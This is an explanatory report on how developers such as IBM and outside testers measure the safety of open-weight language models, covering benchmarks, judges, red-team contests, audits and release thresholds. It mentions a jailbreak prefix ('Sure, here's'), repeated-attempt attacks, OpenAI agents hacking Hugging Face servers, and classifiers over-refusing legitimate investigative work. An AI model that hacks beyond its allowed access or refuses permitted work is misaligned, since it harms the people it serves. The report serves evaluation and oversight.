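# Developers' Safety Claims and Independent Tests of Open-Weight Language Models

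## What developers report about open-weight models and who else tests them

An open-weight model is a language model that anyone can run and alter because its weights are available to download. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send text in and get text back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control every interaction with the helper, while others let people take it home. The term "open source" differs slightly in that it describes software whose source code is public, though some models are both open-weight and open source.

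Open-weight models appeal to businesses mostly because they offer control. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records to another company. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that users can customise such a model and cut their costs, and that the provider cannot later change it or switch it off. The licence determines what a business may do with its copy. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, allows commercial use and modification.

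A company can fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further on chosen examples) to draft insurance letters, but someone else can use fine-tuning to remove its safety training, and the developer can't control the modified copy. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight AI by the European think tank CFG, stresses that nobody can contain a model after its release. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, CBS News reported.

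IBM's Granite is a family of open-weight models for business customers. The current language models have 3, 8 or 30 billion parameters, and IBM publishes them under the Apache 2.0 licence. Version 4.1 came out on 29 April 2026. Version 4.2 followed on 25 August and added built-in reasoning, which means that the model writes out its working before it answers. In its launch announcement, *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, IBM markets the models for use in agents, which are programs that carry out office or coding tasks in many steps, either in the cloud or on a customer's own premises. Granite scored 95% on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which IBM says is 23 percentage points above the next-best model. The index grades how much a developer discloses, so a model with a high score could still behave badly.

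### What a model card contains

Developers publish a model card with each release, a document that states the model's uses, limits and test scores. IBM's *Granite-4.1-8B* (2026), for example, first gives the developer, release date, licence and twelve supported languages, then lists intended uses such as summarising text and calling outside software tools. It goes on to provide sample code, a long table of results, the architecture and a short account of the training. IBM warns in a closing passage on limitations that the model may produce "inaccurate, biased, or unsafe responses" and urges users to run safety tests suited to their own tasks.

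The results table lists three safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, meant to show how often a model gives harmful replies. The 8-billion-parameter model's three scores range from 75.57 to 95.80. These results are developer-reported, meaning that IBM both measured and published them. IBM fills in the table's metric column for every coding and mathematics test but leaves it blank for the safety tests. It also gives no indication in the card of who or what judged the replies, or under which settings. Four months later, IBM published *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), which has twenty rows of results and no safety benchmarks.

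### From one prompt to a percentage

A tester who wants to know whether a model will help with petty fraud might write this prompt: "Write me a doctor's note saying I have the flu, so I can skip work on Friday." Getting from that prompt to a figure in a table takes five steps, and the tester has some discretion at each.

The first choice is which prompts to use. A blunt request like this one is easy for a model to recognise. The tester could disguise it as a scene in a play, or use a jailbreak, an attack meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an added instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 blunt requests but 60 of 100 disguised ones. A benchmark of blunt requests would report a refusal rate of 98%, and a benchmark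 with equal numbers of both would report 79%.

Next the tester sets the model's options in the test harness, the software that sends prompts to the model and scores its replies. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), the temperature (how much chance affects the choice of each word) and the maximum length of a reply. With Granite 4.2, the tester also chooses whether the model reasons at length, briefly or not at all. IBM's documentation page, *Granite 4.2*, recommends a temperature of 1.0 in all three modes. The IBM card suggests a limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) with reasoning and 2,048 without. With a limit of 100 tokens, the harness could cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning, and a reply with no sick note in it will probably pass as safe.

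Generation involves chance, so at a temperature of 1.0 the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a finished note on the next. If the model writes the note one time in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of recording a safe reply. A tester who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting the note at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), provided the runs are independent. Real attackers can also ask repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards around half of the time when they have ten attempts.

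Temperature also affects how much repeated attempts help. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate for a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became far more varied. A tester who tries each prompt only once would hardly notice this change, but it matters over ten attempts, which help a lot with a prompt that works occasionally and not at all with one that never works.

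A judge then decides whether each reply counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier, another language model, or a simple program that searches for stock phrases. For example, a model asked for a fake sick note might reply, "I'm sorry you're not feeling well, here is a note you can use", and then write the note. A program that searches for "I'm sorry" will count this as a refusal, although a human reader would see that the model wrote the fake note. Some replies are hard for any judge to classify, such as an honest email asking for Friday off or a blank form with no doctor's name on it.

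Chouldechova and colleagues therefore separate the judge from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks company policy. People care about the standard, and the judge is often a poor substitute for it. A precise standard can still be a bad one, such as a rule that any reply containing the word "hibiscus" is harmful.

Safety scores also depend on how results are averaged. If a benchmark has 90 prompts about insults and 10 about fraud, a model that fails only five of the fraud prompts is 95% safe when averaged over all prompts, but 75% safe when the two category scores are averaged. Results also differ depending on whether attempts or people are counted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests, includes a contest from November 2026 in which 2.8% of attempts broke through a model's safeguards, but 1,179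 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, succeeded at least once.

Performance scores have the same problem. The Granite 4.2 card lists a score of 58.06 for the 8-billion-parameter model on τ³-bench, a test for agents, and labels it an average. IBM's product page, *Granite*, lists 68.05 for the same model, labeled "pass@1", which usually means success on the first try. IBM doesn't explain the difference in either place.

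### Why "95% safe" is not yet a finding

Testers report results as either an attack success rate or a safety score. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain a harmful reply that succeed, under a stated attack and judge. The safety score, which model cards often give, is the share of replies that are safe, so higher is better. An attack success rate of 5% and a safety score of 95% can describe the same result.

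Neither number can be interpreted without knowing the prompts and how the judge scored the responses. A model could reach 95% because it resists clever attacks, or because the prompts were blunt and the judge counted any apology as a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless comparisons to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. More patients and tighter error bars would not fix that trial, because the two rates measure different things. They argue that attack success rates support a comparison when the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own quantity validly. Much marketing fails that test. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, for example, describes the company's models as "outperforming similar models across core safety benchmarks" without naming the similar models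 or the benchmarks alongside the claim.

A model can also score 100% by refusing everything. A clinic's request for a template for its doctors' sick notes is harmless but resembles the fraudulent one. Refusing it is over-refusal, which a benchmark made up only of harmful prompts cannot detect, so testers also need a set of harmless prompts. Over-refusal can do damage. CBS News reports that OpenAI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

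Some businesses add a guard model, a separate model that screens the main model's prompts or replies. IBM says its guard model, Granite Guardian, works with any language model, open or closed, and flags problems such as abusive language, invented facts and jailbreak attempts. A guard might catch a harmful reply after the main model has written it, so a score for the two together doesn't measure the main model alone. Anyone who downloads the weights can also leave the guard out.

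### Who tests, and with what access

An outside test is one done by anyone other than the developer, even if the developer pays for it. Some outside testers are red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Access varies considerably by type of tester.

| Tester | Usual work | Normal access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Benchmarks and attacks before release | Weights, training data, unfinished versions |
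| Paid red team | Attacks on the developer's behalf | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes before release |
| Security company | Its own attacks and private benchmarks | Downloaded weights or a public service |
| Academic group | New attacks, new benchmarks, repeat tests | Downloaded weights, rarely the full training data |
| Industry consortium | A shared benchmark for many developers' models | Released models, sometimes early versions from members |
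| Government institute | Tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking | Released weights, early versions by agreement |

IBM tests Granite with ARES, a red-teaming tool that it has made public. It also runs a bug bounty with the security firm HackerOne, paying outsiders who report flaws. IBM's Japanese page *Graniteの信頼、安全、そしてセキュリティー* lists rewards of up to $100,000 for successful jailbreaks in a business setting. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks and keeps the prompts private so that they stay out of training data. By early December 2026 it had published reports on 78 models, and the most recent reports covered closed models. It has also tested open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which was the easiest to break in the November contest, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded.

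Government institutes have concentrated on testing what models can do rather than what they refuse to do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint British and American study of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of its tests measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. According to The Decoder, the British institute separately estimated that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

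With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer for access, and the developer can change the model halfway through a study. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model such as IBM's Granite without asking the developer, fix the settings, run as many prompts as their budget allows, and let others repeat the test on the same file.

Outside testers can't start until release day unless the developer gives them early access, and any flaw they find later remains in the copies people have already made. IBM gave the accountancy firm EY and the defence company Lockheed Martin early access to Granite 4.0, though to test its capabilities on important business uses. Most of what is known about a model's safety on release day therefore comes from the checks its developer chose to run. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues,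 2026) reviewed how developers and others had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026, and checked them against four practices designed for the particular risks of open weights. Most families met none of the practices, and one met all four.

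## Three views on whose results to believe

A hospital that wants to use an open-weight model to draft discharge letters has little evidence to judge it by in the week it is released. The hospital can read the developer's scores and perhaps one or two outside tests, which may measure something unrelated to letters, such as hacking ability. More outside results will appear later, and some may conflict with the developer's.

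The hospital can find support for three policies. Some people would treat the developer's figures as a sound starting point. Others would let outside tests overrule them. A third group thinks neither kind of general score is much of a guide to how a system will handle discharge letters, so the hospital must test its own. Almost no one holds only one of these views. IBM publishes its Granite scores with some confidence and still tells users to run their own safety tests. People disagree mainly about what to believe when such tests are missing, too expensive or in conflict with the published numbers.

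### Start with the developer's figures

IBM presents openness as a main reason to trust Granite. Heiko Ludwig, who manages the data platforms behind the models, sums up the pitch as "Here is how the sausage is made". According to IBM, its researchers test Granite on the latest safety benchmarks and use red-teaming tools from other companies. Their evaluation software, SAGE, combines test code from the wider research community in a single interface. Because outsiders can also use public benchmarks, they can try to reproduce a Granite score they doubt where IBM has disclosed the settings and the judge.

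Developers also have an advantage in timing, since outsiders can seldom test a model before its release. Even Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who call for much more outside testing in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that company statements may benefit from "substantial insider access". If a developer notices during training that its model gives fraud advice in Spanish, it can fix the problem before anyone downloads the model, whereas an outsider who notices a month after release can only publish a warning.

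A false claim becomes risky for a developer once the weights are public. The published copy of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter against prohibiting open weights, lists more than 200 signatories, including IBM, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open models let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine a model's behaviour and find its weaknesses, and they point to open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The same community could catch a developer that inflated its scores, and a company that sells to banks and hospitals has a lot to lose from being caught.

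The signatories wrote to influence policy, however, and don't discuss whether buyers should believe a model card. The argument also depends on someone checking the model. Thousands of people will examine a famous model, but an 8-billion-parameter model for business use may get much less attention. IBM released Granite 4.2 four months after 4.1, which leaves a sceptic little time to publish before customers move on.

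IBM's bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to check Granite and suggests that the company is at least looking for the model's flaws. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* explains that invited researchers attack Granite with its guard model, Granite Guardian, switched on, because IBM expects businesses to run the two together. A team at IBM Research reads the reports and uses them to generate new training data.

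### What IBM's indemnity covers

Some sellers go further and accept a share of the legal risk. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses, and IBM offers one for Granite as "a testament to the rigor" of its development and testing. The reasoning is sensible, because a company that has to pay when it is wrong will probably check more carefully than one that only publishes a score. But IBM doesn't promise to pay when the model gives a harmful reply, so the indemnity doesn't support a safety score.

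In its Granite 4.0 announcement, IBM promises uncapped indemnity against third-party intellectual property claims over content that Granite generated on watsonx.ai, IBM's AI platform. IBM doesn't indemnify copies from third-party sites such as Hugging Face, according to its *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai*. A hospital that downloads the weights from there to keep patient records on its own servers therefore gets no indemnity.

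Under IBM's *Client Relationship Agreement for G-Cloud 15* (2025), a contract for British public bodies that buy cloud services, IBM defends the client against lawsuits claiming that an IBM product infringes a patent or copyright, and pays the final award or a settlement it has approved. The client has to report the claim promptly, hand over information and let IBM run the defence. For other claims, IBM pays only direct damages, up to 125% of what the client paid for the product, counting at most 12 months of recurring charges. It does not cover lost profits or consequential losses, and it gives no warranty that the product is fit for a particular purpose.

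Suppose a council pays £4,000 a month to have Granite draft replies to residents. If a publisher sues over a copied passage in one of the replies, the protection IBM advertises has no cap. If Granite wrongly tells hundreds of residents that they qualify for a tax discount, the council would probably have to show that IBM failed to use "commercially reasonable care and skill". It could then normally recover no more than £60,000, or 125% of a year's charges. IBM also says in its terms for the models that it provides their output to "augment, not replace" human decisions.

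IBM says it filtered pirated content out of Granite's training data, and a mistake there could cost the company substantial money. The indemnity is therefore decent evidence about the data, but it is hardly evidence that Granite refuses to write fake sick notes.

### Give outside tests priority

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", even when the companies are honest. People who built a model together may share the same blind spots and talk themselves out of their doubts. Managers with a launch date may press a safety team to narrow its work or approve a release early.

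IBM's Granite models show how a developer can choose which test results to report. On its product page for Granite 4.1, IBM gave each model's score on AttaQ, a safety benchmark, including 81.19 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The table for Granite 4.2 has no safety score, and neither does that version's model card. IBM may have wanted to emphasize the new model's skill as an agent, but a reader can't tell whether the safety score went up or down, or whether IBM measured it.

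At IBM, Nathalie Baracaldo's team also uses safety benchmarks to find Granite's weak spots, then generates training data to fix them. This may well make Granite safer, but it makes the benchmarks a less neutral check. The developer then decides what to publish, and Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

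They add an economic argument. Careful testing costs money, and a careless developer can make much the same claims for less. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the careful developer gains nothing from the extra spending. An outside audit would let it prove that its testing was more careful. Brundage and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they blame partly on excessive self-certification in an industry with an otherwise strong safety record.

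Brundage and colleagues call their remedy frontier AI auditing. An auditor with secure access to non-public information would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal has four assurance levels. At level 1, which is about the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires the auditor to see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would choose their own measures, and a finding would lapse once its assumptions stopped holding, for instance after a major update to the model.

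Outside checks can also fail. Brundage and colleagues use Enron and Wirecard to illustrate what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditing firms and developers. Standard contracts would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the demand for audits.

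The proposal only partly fits Granite. Brundage and colleagues wrote it for the most capable closed models and say that "only a subset" applies to open weights. Much of it concerns access, and outsiders can get much of that access by downloading the model. But they still need the developer's cooperation to see test results left out of the model card or the arguments inside the company before launch. OpenAI set a precedent by having outsiders review the safety work behind gpt-oss, its open-weight release.

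Even when developers bring in outside testers, they often keep control of the results. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades AI companies on safety and gives them credit for outside testing. For an indicator in a late 2025 edition, the institute recorded who had tested eight developers' models, what access the testers had, and who controlled publication. It compared the answers with the EU's code of practice, which normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk.

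| Developer and model | Outside testers | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including METR and two government institutes | Free for tests of the released model; findings from before release need approval |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Used but not named | Company staff rate the outputs and write the reports |
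| xAI, Grok-4 | Used but not named | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Testers may publish after release without approval |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Llama 4 and R1 are open-weight models that anyone could download, so outsiders may well have tested both, but the institute found no such tests to record. Many of the other entries come from the companies' own survey answers, so the index relies partly on what developers report, even though it gives credit for outside scrutiny.

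Outsiders produce a lot of evidence once a model is out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) looked at 248 sources that reported evaluations after release and classed 211 of them as fully third-party. A hospital that waits will often have something to read besides the model card, though perhaps nothing about the model it wants.

### Test the system you will use

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) begins with the claim someone wants to make. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That 75% score is fairly good evidence that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is poor evidence that the model reasons as well as a human expert, because expert reasoning also takes common sense and the ability to adapt. The same score therefore has more validity for the first claim than for the second.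 Validity means how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use, and a claim that goes further beyond what was tested needs more evidence.

The hospital's claim might be that the model won't put dangerous instructions into a discharge letter. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, and a general safety score could fall short on any of them:

- Content validity is about coverage. A benchmark full of insults and bomb recipes may contain no drug doses.
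- Criterion validity is about agreement with a trusted standard or a later outcome, such as the errors that pharmacists find in the letters.
- Construct validity is about whether the test captures the intended concept. A model that refuses rude requests may be polite without being medically careful.
- External validity is about whether the result holds in other settings, such as the hospital's own letter templates.
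- Consequential validity is about the effects of using the score. A high one might persuade doctors to stop reading the letters before they sign them.

A general score can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues object to throwing out imperfect benchmarks, because a test that can't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. The hospital could use published safety scores to rule out a model that helps with obvious fraud, then test the remaining candidates on letters. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote Salaudeen's paper, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for extra assessments of how systems act in particular high-risk settings.

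Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between models but can't find a suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. They warn that the existence of a benchmark doesn't mean it validates a claim about deployment. Their tool, SimpleAudit, has one language model play the user and probe the candidate over several turns. Another model grades each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The score is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The tool also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0. A candidate graded 4, 4, 4 and 0 scores 75, the same as one graded 3 in all four scenarios, but its critical rate is 25% rather than 0%.

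Before comparing real candidates, Gautam and colleagues checked that the tool responded to safety by giving it ordinary models and copies with the refusal behaviour removed. With the more reliable judges and probing models, it scored at least 0.89 at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The candidate also explained more of the variation in scores than the judge or the probing model did. For ordinary models, a single run typically landed 8.3 points away from the ten-run score, compared with 0.9 points for the average of nine runs.

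They then ran two open-weight families, Borealis and Gemma 3, through 36 Norwegian scenarios at four sizes. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 6 points higher overall and had a critical rate of 15.3%, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But on the language scenarios, Borealis had the higher critical rate at three of the four sizes, including the largest. An agency that cares most about severe language failures could reasonably prefer Gemma despite its lower overall score. The 27-billion-parameter Borealis also averaged only 43.7 out of 100, and Gautam and colleagues say their results don't clear any model for use.

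Doing this well is hard. A judge with only 4 billion parameters passed or gave a low severity rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated severe. When GPT-5 did the probing, it pushed even the safer models towards failure until the differences between models collapsed. Local experts also have to decide whether the scenarios are the right ones, because a reliable tool can still measure the wrong thing. A small clinic probably can't manage all this. Brundage and colleagues argue that shared audits would spare organisations evaluating advanced systems alone, which would appeal to the clinic even if the audit didn't cover documents such as discharge letters. Gautam and colleagues want the testing tool to be independent of every vendor in the comparison, so a deployer that runs its own tests still has to check who built its tools.

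### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that people can check, such as how a developer produces its scores and what the tests measure. A score from a procedure fixed in advance deserves more trust than the best of several attempts. If safety benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses blunt requests, the hospital learns little from a high score, whoever ran the test.

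Replication matters most to people who start with the developer's figures. If outsiders with the same weights keep getting the same scores, IBM's numbers are more credible. But matching scores don't prove that a test measures what the testers think it does. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

The hospital also needs to know whether good benchmark scores predict how a model behaves when someone attacks it. If they do, it can save money by relying on published scores. Otherwise, it needs to attack the model itself or get results from people who attack models professionally.

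A reported figure also depends on which version of the system was tested. IBM Research reports that jailbreaks succeed only 0.03% of the time on the benchmark HarmBench when Granite is paired with Guardian. A hospital that leaves out Guardian, or fine-tunes Granite on its old letters, is running a different system from the one this figure describes.

People also disagree about who counts as independent. A security firm that the developer pays is an outsider in some sense, and so is a government institute that gets early access by agreement. Enron's outside auditors approved its misleading accounts, so anyone who would let outside tests overrule the developer needs a way to tell which outsiders to trust.

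## How a developer produces its safety figures

IBM uses safety benchmarks both to improve Granite and to score it, so how much a reader can learn from a score depends on how IBM trains the model.

### From written policy to release

IBM begins with about 80 written policies for how Granite should handle questions on sensitive topics. It drafted them with its data governance experts. Under a policy on medical paperwork, for example, the model might have to refuse to write a fake sick note but help a clinic lay out a blank form.

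The safety team then turns each policy into questions and answers using DiGiT, an IBM tool that generates synthetic data (training examples written by a language model). "We create a very specific policy and then generate the data," says Nathalie Baracaldo, who leads the work. Some answers give help and others politely decline. The model being trained learns to imitate both kinds during supervised fine-tuning.

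Next the team runs Granite through safety benchmarks and looks for gaps. If the model keeps complying with requests to forge documents, for example, the team generates more training examples about forgery, trains again and retests. This can go quickly. IBM says its data tools cut the time needed to fine-tune Granite from three months to three weeks on two occasions, though it doesn't say whether either involved safety.

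IBM told Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, about its last steps before releasing a model. According to CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM copies the model partway through training and evaluates the copy. If the copy performs well, IBM staff can use and attack it. IBM runs its final evaluations and red-teaming in an internal testing period before launch, and it also pays outside firms to attack some models. Launch partners receive the weights about a week before everyone else.

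IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* documents a similar cycle in detail for mathematics. The models went through four stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. A stage meant to improve general chat raised scores on a chat benchmark by about 19 points but lowered the maths scores. The final stage, with about 13,500 maths prompts, more than made up the loss. After all four stages, the models scored 3.8 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, and 23.5 points higher on DeepMind Math than they had before reinforcement learning. The article has no comparable before-and-after figures for safety.

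### Why the score can rise faster than safety

The loop can make a model safer. A benchmark exposes a real weakness, and the new examples may teach the model something general about forged documents. It might then refuse to write a fake sick note in Spanish, or one disguised as a prop for a play, even if no training example resembled these requests.

But the model could also learn something much narrower. Suppose it complies with 20 of a benchmark's 100 prompts about fraud. The team studies those 20 failures, writes new training data and cuts the number to 4. Someone who has never seen the benchmark then writes 100 new prompts about fraud. The old model complies with 20 of these and the new one with 14. The model has become safer, but the model card would show an improvement of 16 points, when the improvement on unfamiliar prompts was only 6.

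If the team chooses what to fix by looking at what the benchmark caught, that is enough to cause this, even if nobody cheats or copies test questions into the training data. Weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't cover get less attention and don't affect the score.

Synthetic data may make the problem worse. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says it works well "when the data needs to vary only slightly" and that more diverse examples require people. A language model asked for a thousand variations on a failed prompt may produce prompts that all resemble it. IBM also hired the company DataForce to collect more safety data, which should help if its contributors came up with requests that a language model wouldn't.

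IBM's results for Granite 4.1 contain a possible example from maths. GSM Symbolic takes the kind of problem found in GSM8K and changes details such as the names and numbers. A model that can do the maths should score about as well on both. IBM reports that scores were lower on GSM Symbolic than on GSM8K by 5.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 8.8 points for the 8-billion model and 18.5 points for the 30-billion model. The largest model may have learned the GSM8K questions too well. But it also did worse than the 8-billion model on a multilingual maths test, so the cause could be something else, such as a test harness that misread the format of its answers.

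### What IBM did not measure

A developer can look for the crudest form of this problem by measuring train–test overlap, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it did not measure overlap for Granite 3, but promised a technical report with the figures for Granite 4.

The AttaQ prompts could be in IBM's training data, because IBM trains on text from the web and has put the prompts online. IBM gave Stanford a list of eight steps for processing training data, including filters for duplicates, malware and hateful language, but none of the steps removes test questions. For Granite 4.1, IBM mentions "leakage detection" among its checks on fine-tuning data but doesn't say what kind of leakage. Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling tools, reviewed the Granite 4.2 documents in *Data Story* (2026) and found no description of a procedure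 for removing benchmark questions. The review also notes that IBM's check for duplicates in the fine-tuning data catches only exact copies. Such a check would miss a test question with one changed word.

IBM also didn't measure how risky Granite 3 was before its safety training. It says the model at that point is a base model, which continues text and hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so benchmarks written for chat models don't suit it. That is a fair objection to testing the base model, but IBM could instead fine-tune a second copy of it on the same data without the safety examples, then run both fine-tuned models on the same benchmark.

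Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the final score comes from the safety training. If the second copy scored 0.78 on AttaQ and the released model scored 0.85, the training contributed little. If the second copy scored 0.30, the training contributed a lot, and anyone who removed it from a downloaded copy by fine-tuning might have a much more dangerous model.

### Tests the developer hasn't trained against

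A developer can check more directly whether an improvement is general by using held-out tests, which it did not use to guide training.

Ai2, the non-profit research institute that makes the Olmo models, reports Olmo 3's results on the benchmarks it used during development separately from results on four that its team had left unseen, so readers can compare progress on the two groups. If a new version gains 10 points on the development benchmarks and 9 on the unseen ones, most of the improvement carried over. A gain of only 2 on the unseen ones would suggest that the team had mostly got better at its own tests. Comparing one model's raw scores on the two groups isn't enough, because the unseen tests may simply be harder. Readers also need scores on both groups from an earlier version or a rival model.

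Amazon separated testing from development by using an outside AI testing company, Chatterbox Labs, to test its Nova models. The Nova team was not allowed to see the test set, so it couldn't write training data for the particular prompts its model would fail, at least until it got detailed results back. After that, even a secret test gradually becomes a development test, because a team that learns its model did badly on fraud will work on improving it in that area.

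But secrecy makes a score harder for others to check. IBM publishes the AttaQ prompts, so a sceptic can download them and repeat the test, and Stanford gave IBM a point for this. Publication also makes it easier for the prompts to end up in training data, including IBM's. A developer could reasonably report results on one public benchmark that others can reproduce and one private benchmark that it has never trained against. IBM's three safety results for Granite 4.1 all come from named benchmarks, and IBM doesn't say whether it held any of them back.

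### The AttaQ threshold

IBM told Stanford CRFM that any Granite model must average at least 0.8 before release on AttaQ, a set of hostile questions that IBM wrote. The average covers seven categories: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. IBM holds back a model that scores lower until it improves the model's safety.

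A public threshold is useful because it commits IBM to a standard before the results come in. The Granite 4.1 scores look like this:

| Safety benchmark | 3 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 93.95 | 95.80 | 96.41 |
| AttaQ | 81.88 | 81.19 | 85.76 |
| Tülu 3 safety average | 66.84 | 75.57 | 78.19 |

IBM states the threshold as 0.8 but gives the AttaQ scores as numbers in the eighties, with no unit. These scores are probably the same measure multiplied by 100. In its answers to Stanford, IBM gave Granite 3.0's results by category, ranging from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, and said that higher is better. Those scores average 0.85, which would be 85 on the larger scale, similar to the Granite 4.1 figures. In the same answers, IBM also lists an AttaQ score of 8.15, which fits neither scale and may be a misplaced decimal point.

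If the scales match, all three models passed: the 30-billion model by 5.76 points, the 3-billion model by 1.88 and the 8-billion model by 1.19. IBM also doesn't say whether the scores on the card are averages of the seven category scores, as the release rule requires, or averages over all the prompts. The 8-billion model's margin is small enough that the method of averaging could affect whether it passed.

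Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 0.85 in six categories and 0.50 on leaks of personal information averages exactly 0.8, so it would pass. A hospital would probably not want to use that model with patient records. A minimum score for each category would catch the problem.

Retesting makes the threshold easier to pass. Suppose a model's true average is 79 and its results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. It has about a 16% chance of reaching 80 on a single test. If the team tests it five times while making small changes that don't help, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 58%. IBM doesn't disclose how many attempts a model gets or how much its AttaQ scores vary between runs. A developer could avoid this problem by using AttaQ during development and a fresh set of prompts for the final decision.

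The choice of benchmark also matters a lot. None of the three models reaches 80 on the Tülu 3 safety average, but all of them exceed 93 on SALAD-Bench. A score of 80 means different things on different tests, so these results don't show that IBM should have held the models back. But a buyer learns little from "passed the safety threshold" without knowing which test was used.

### What a 95% transparency score certifies

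All these disclosures come from answers IBM wrote for the 2025 edition of the transparency index. Stanford's graders awarded a point for each answer that disclosed enough.

Under Stanford CRFM's rules, a developer can earn points by admitting that it didn't do something. Ten of the indicators cover risk testing, safety training and release thresholds, and a developer could earn seven of those ten points by stating that it had no outside testers, no safety training and no threshold. IBM received a point for disclosing its 0.8 rule, and a company that said it had no rule would have received the same point.

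Under the rules, IBM lost a point because it trains Granite for safety but published no code for measuring the effect of that training. Oddly, a developer that reported no attempt to reduce risk would have earned that point. IBM also lost a point for not measuring train–test overlap, but it got one for explaining why it hadn't tested the model before safety training.

A high score also doesn't mean that every number is right. IBM got its point for disclosing capability tests even though the answer included the puzzling AttaQ score of 8.15. The answers mostly describe Granite 3, with some details about early Granite 4 models, so a buyer can't learn from them how IBM tested Granite 4.2, which came out in August 2026.

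IBM still deserves credit for its disclosures. It told Stanford that 26% of the staff on its model team work under the director of model safety. It also put its release rule in writing and admitted to two gaps in its measurements. A less open company might have the same gaps without buyers knowing. The 95% is good evidence that IBM explains how it makes Granite.

### Three safety scores, then none

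IBM was less forthcoming with Granite 4.2. The lack of safety scores on its card, as copied on the model-hosting site Replicate, may have an innocent explanation, which is that IBM replaced almost its entire list of tests. Only two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, appear on both cards under the same name. But IBM found replacements in every other area:

| Area | Examples from the 4.1 card | Examples from the 4.2 card |
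|---|---|---|
| Maths | GSM8K, Minerva Math | AIME25, HMMT |
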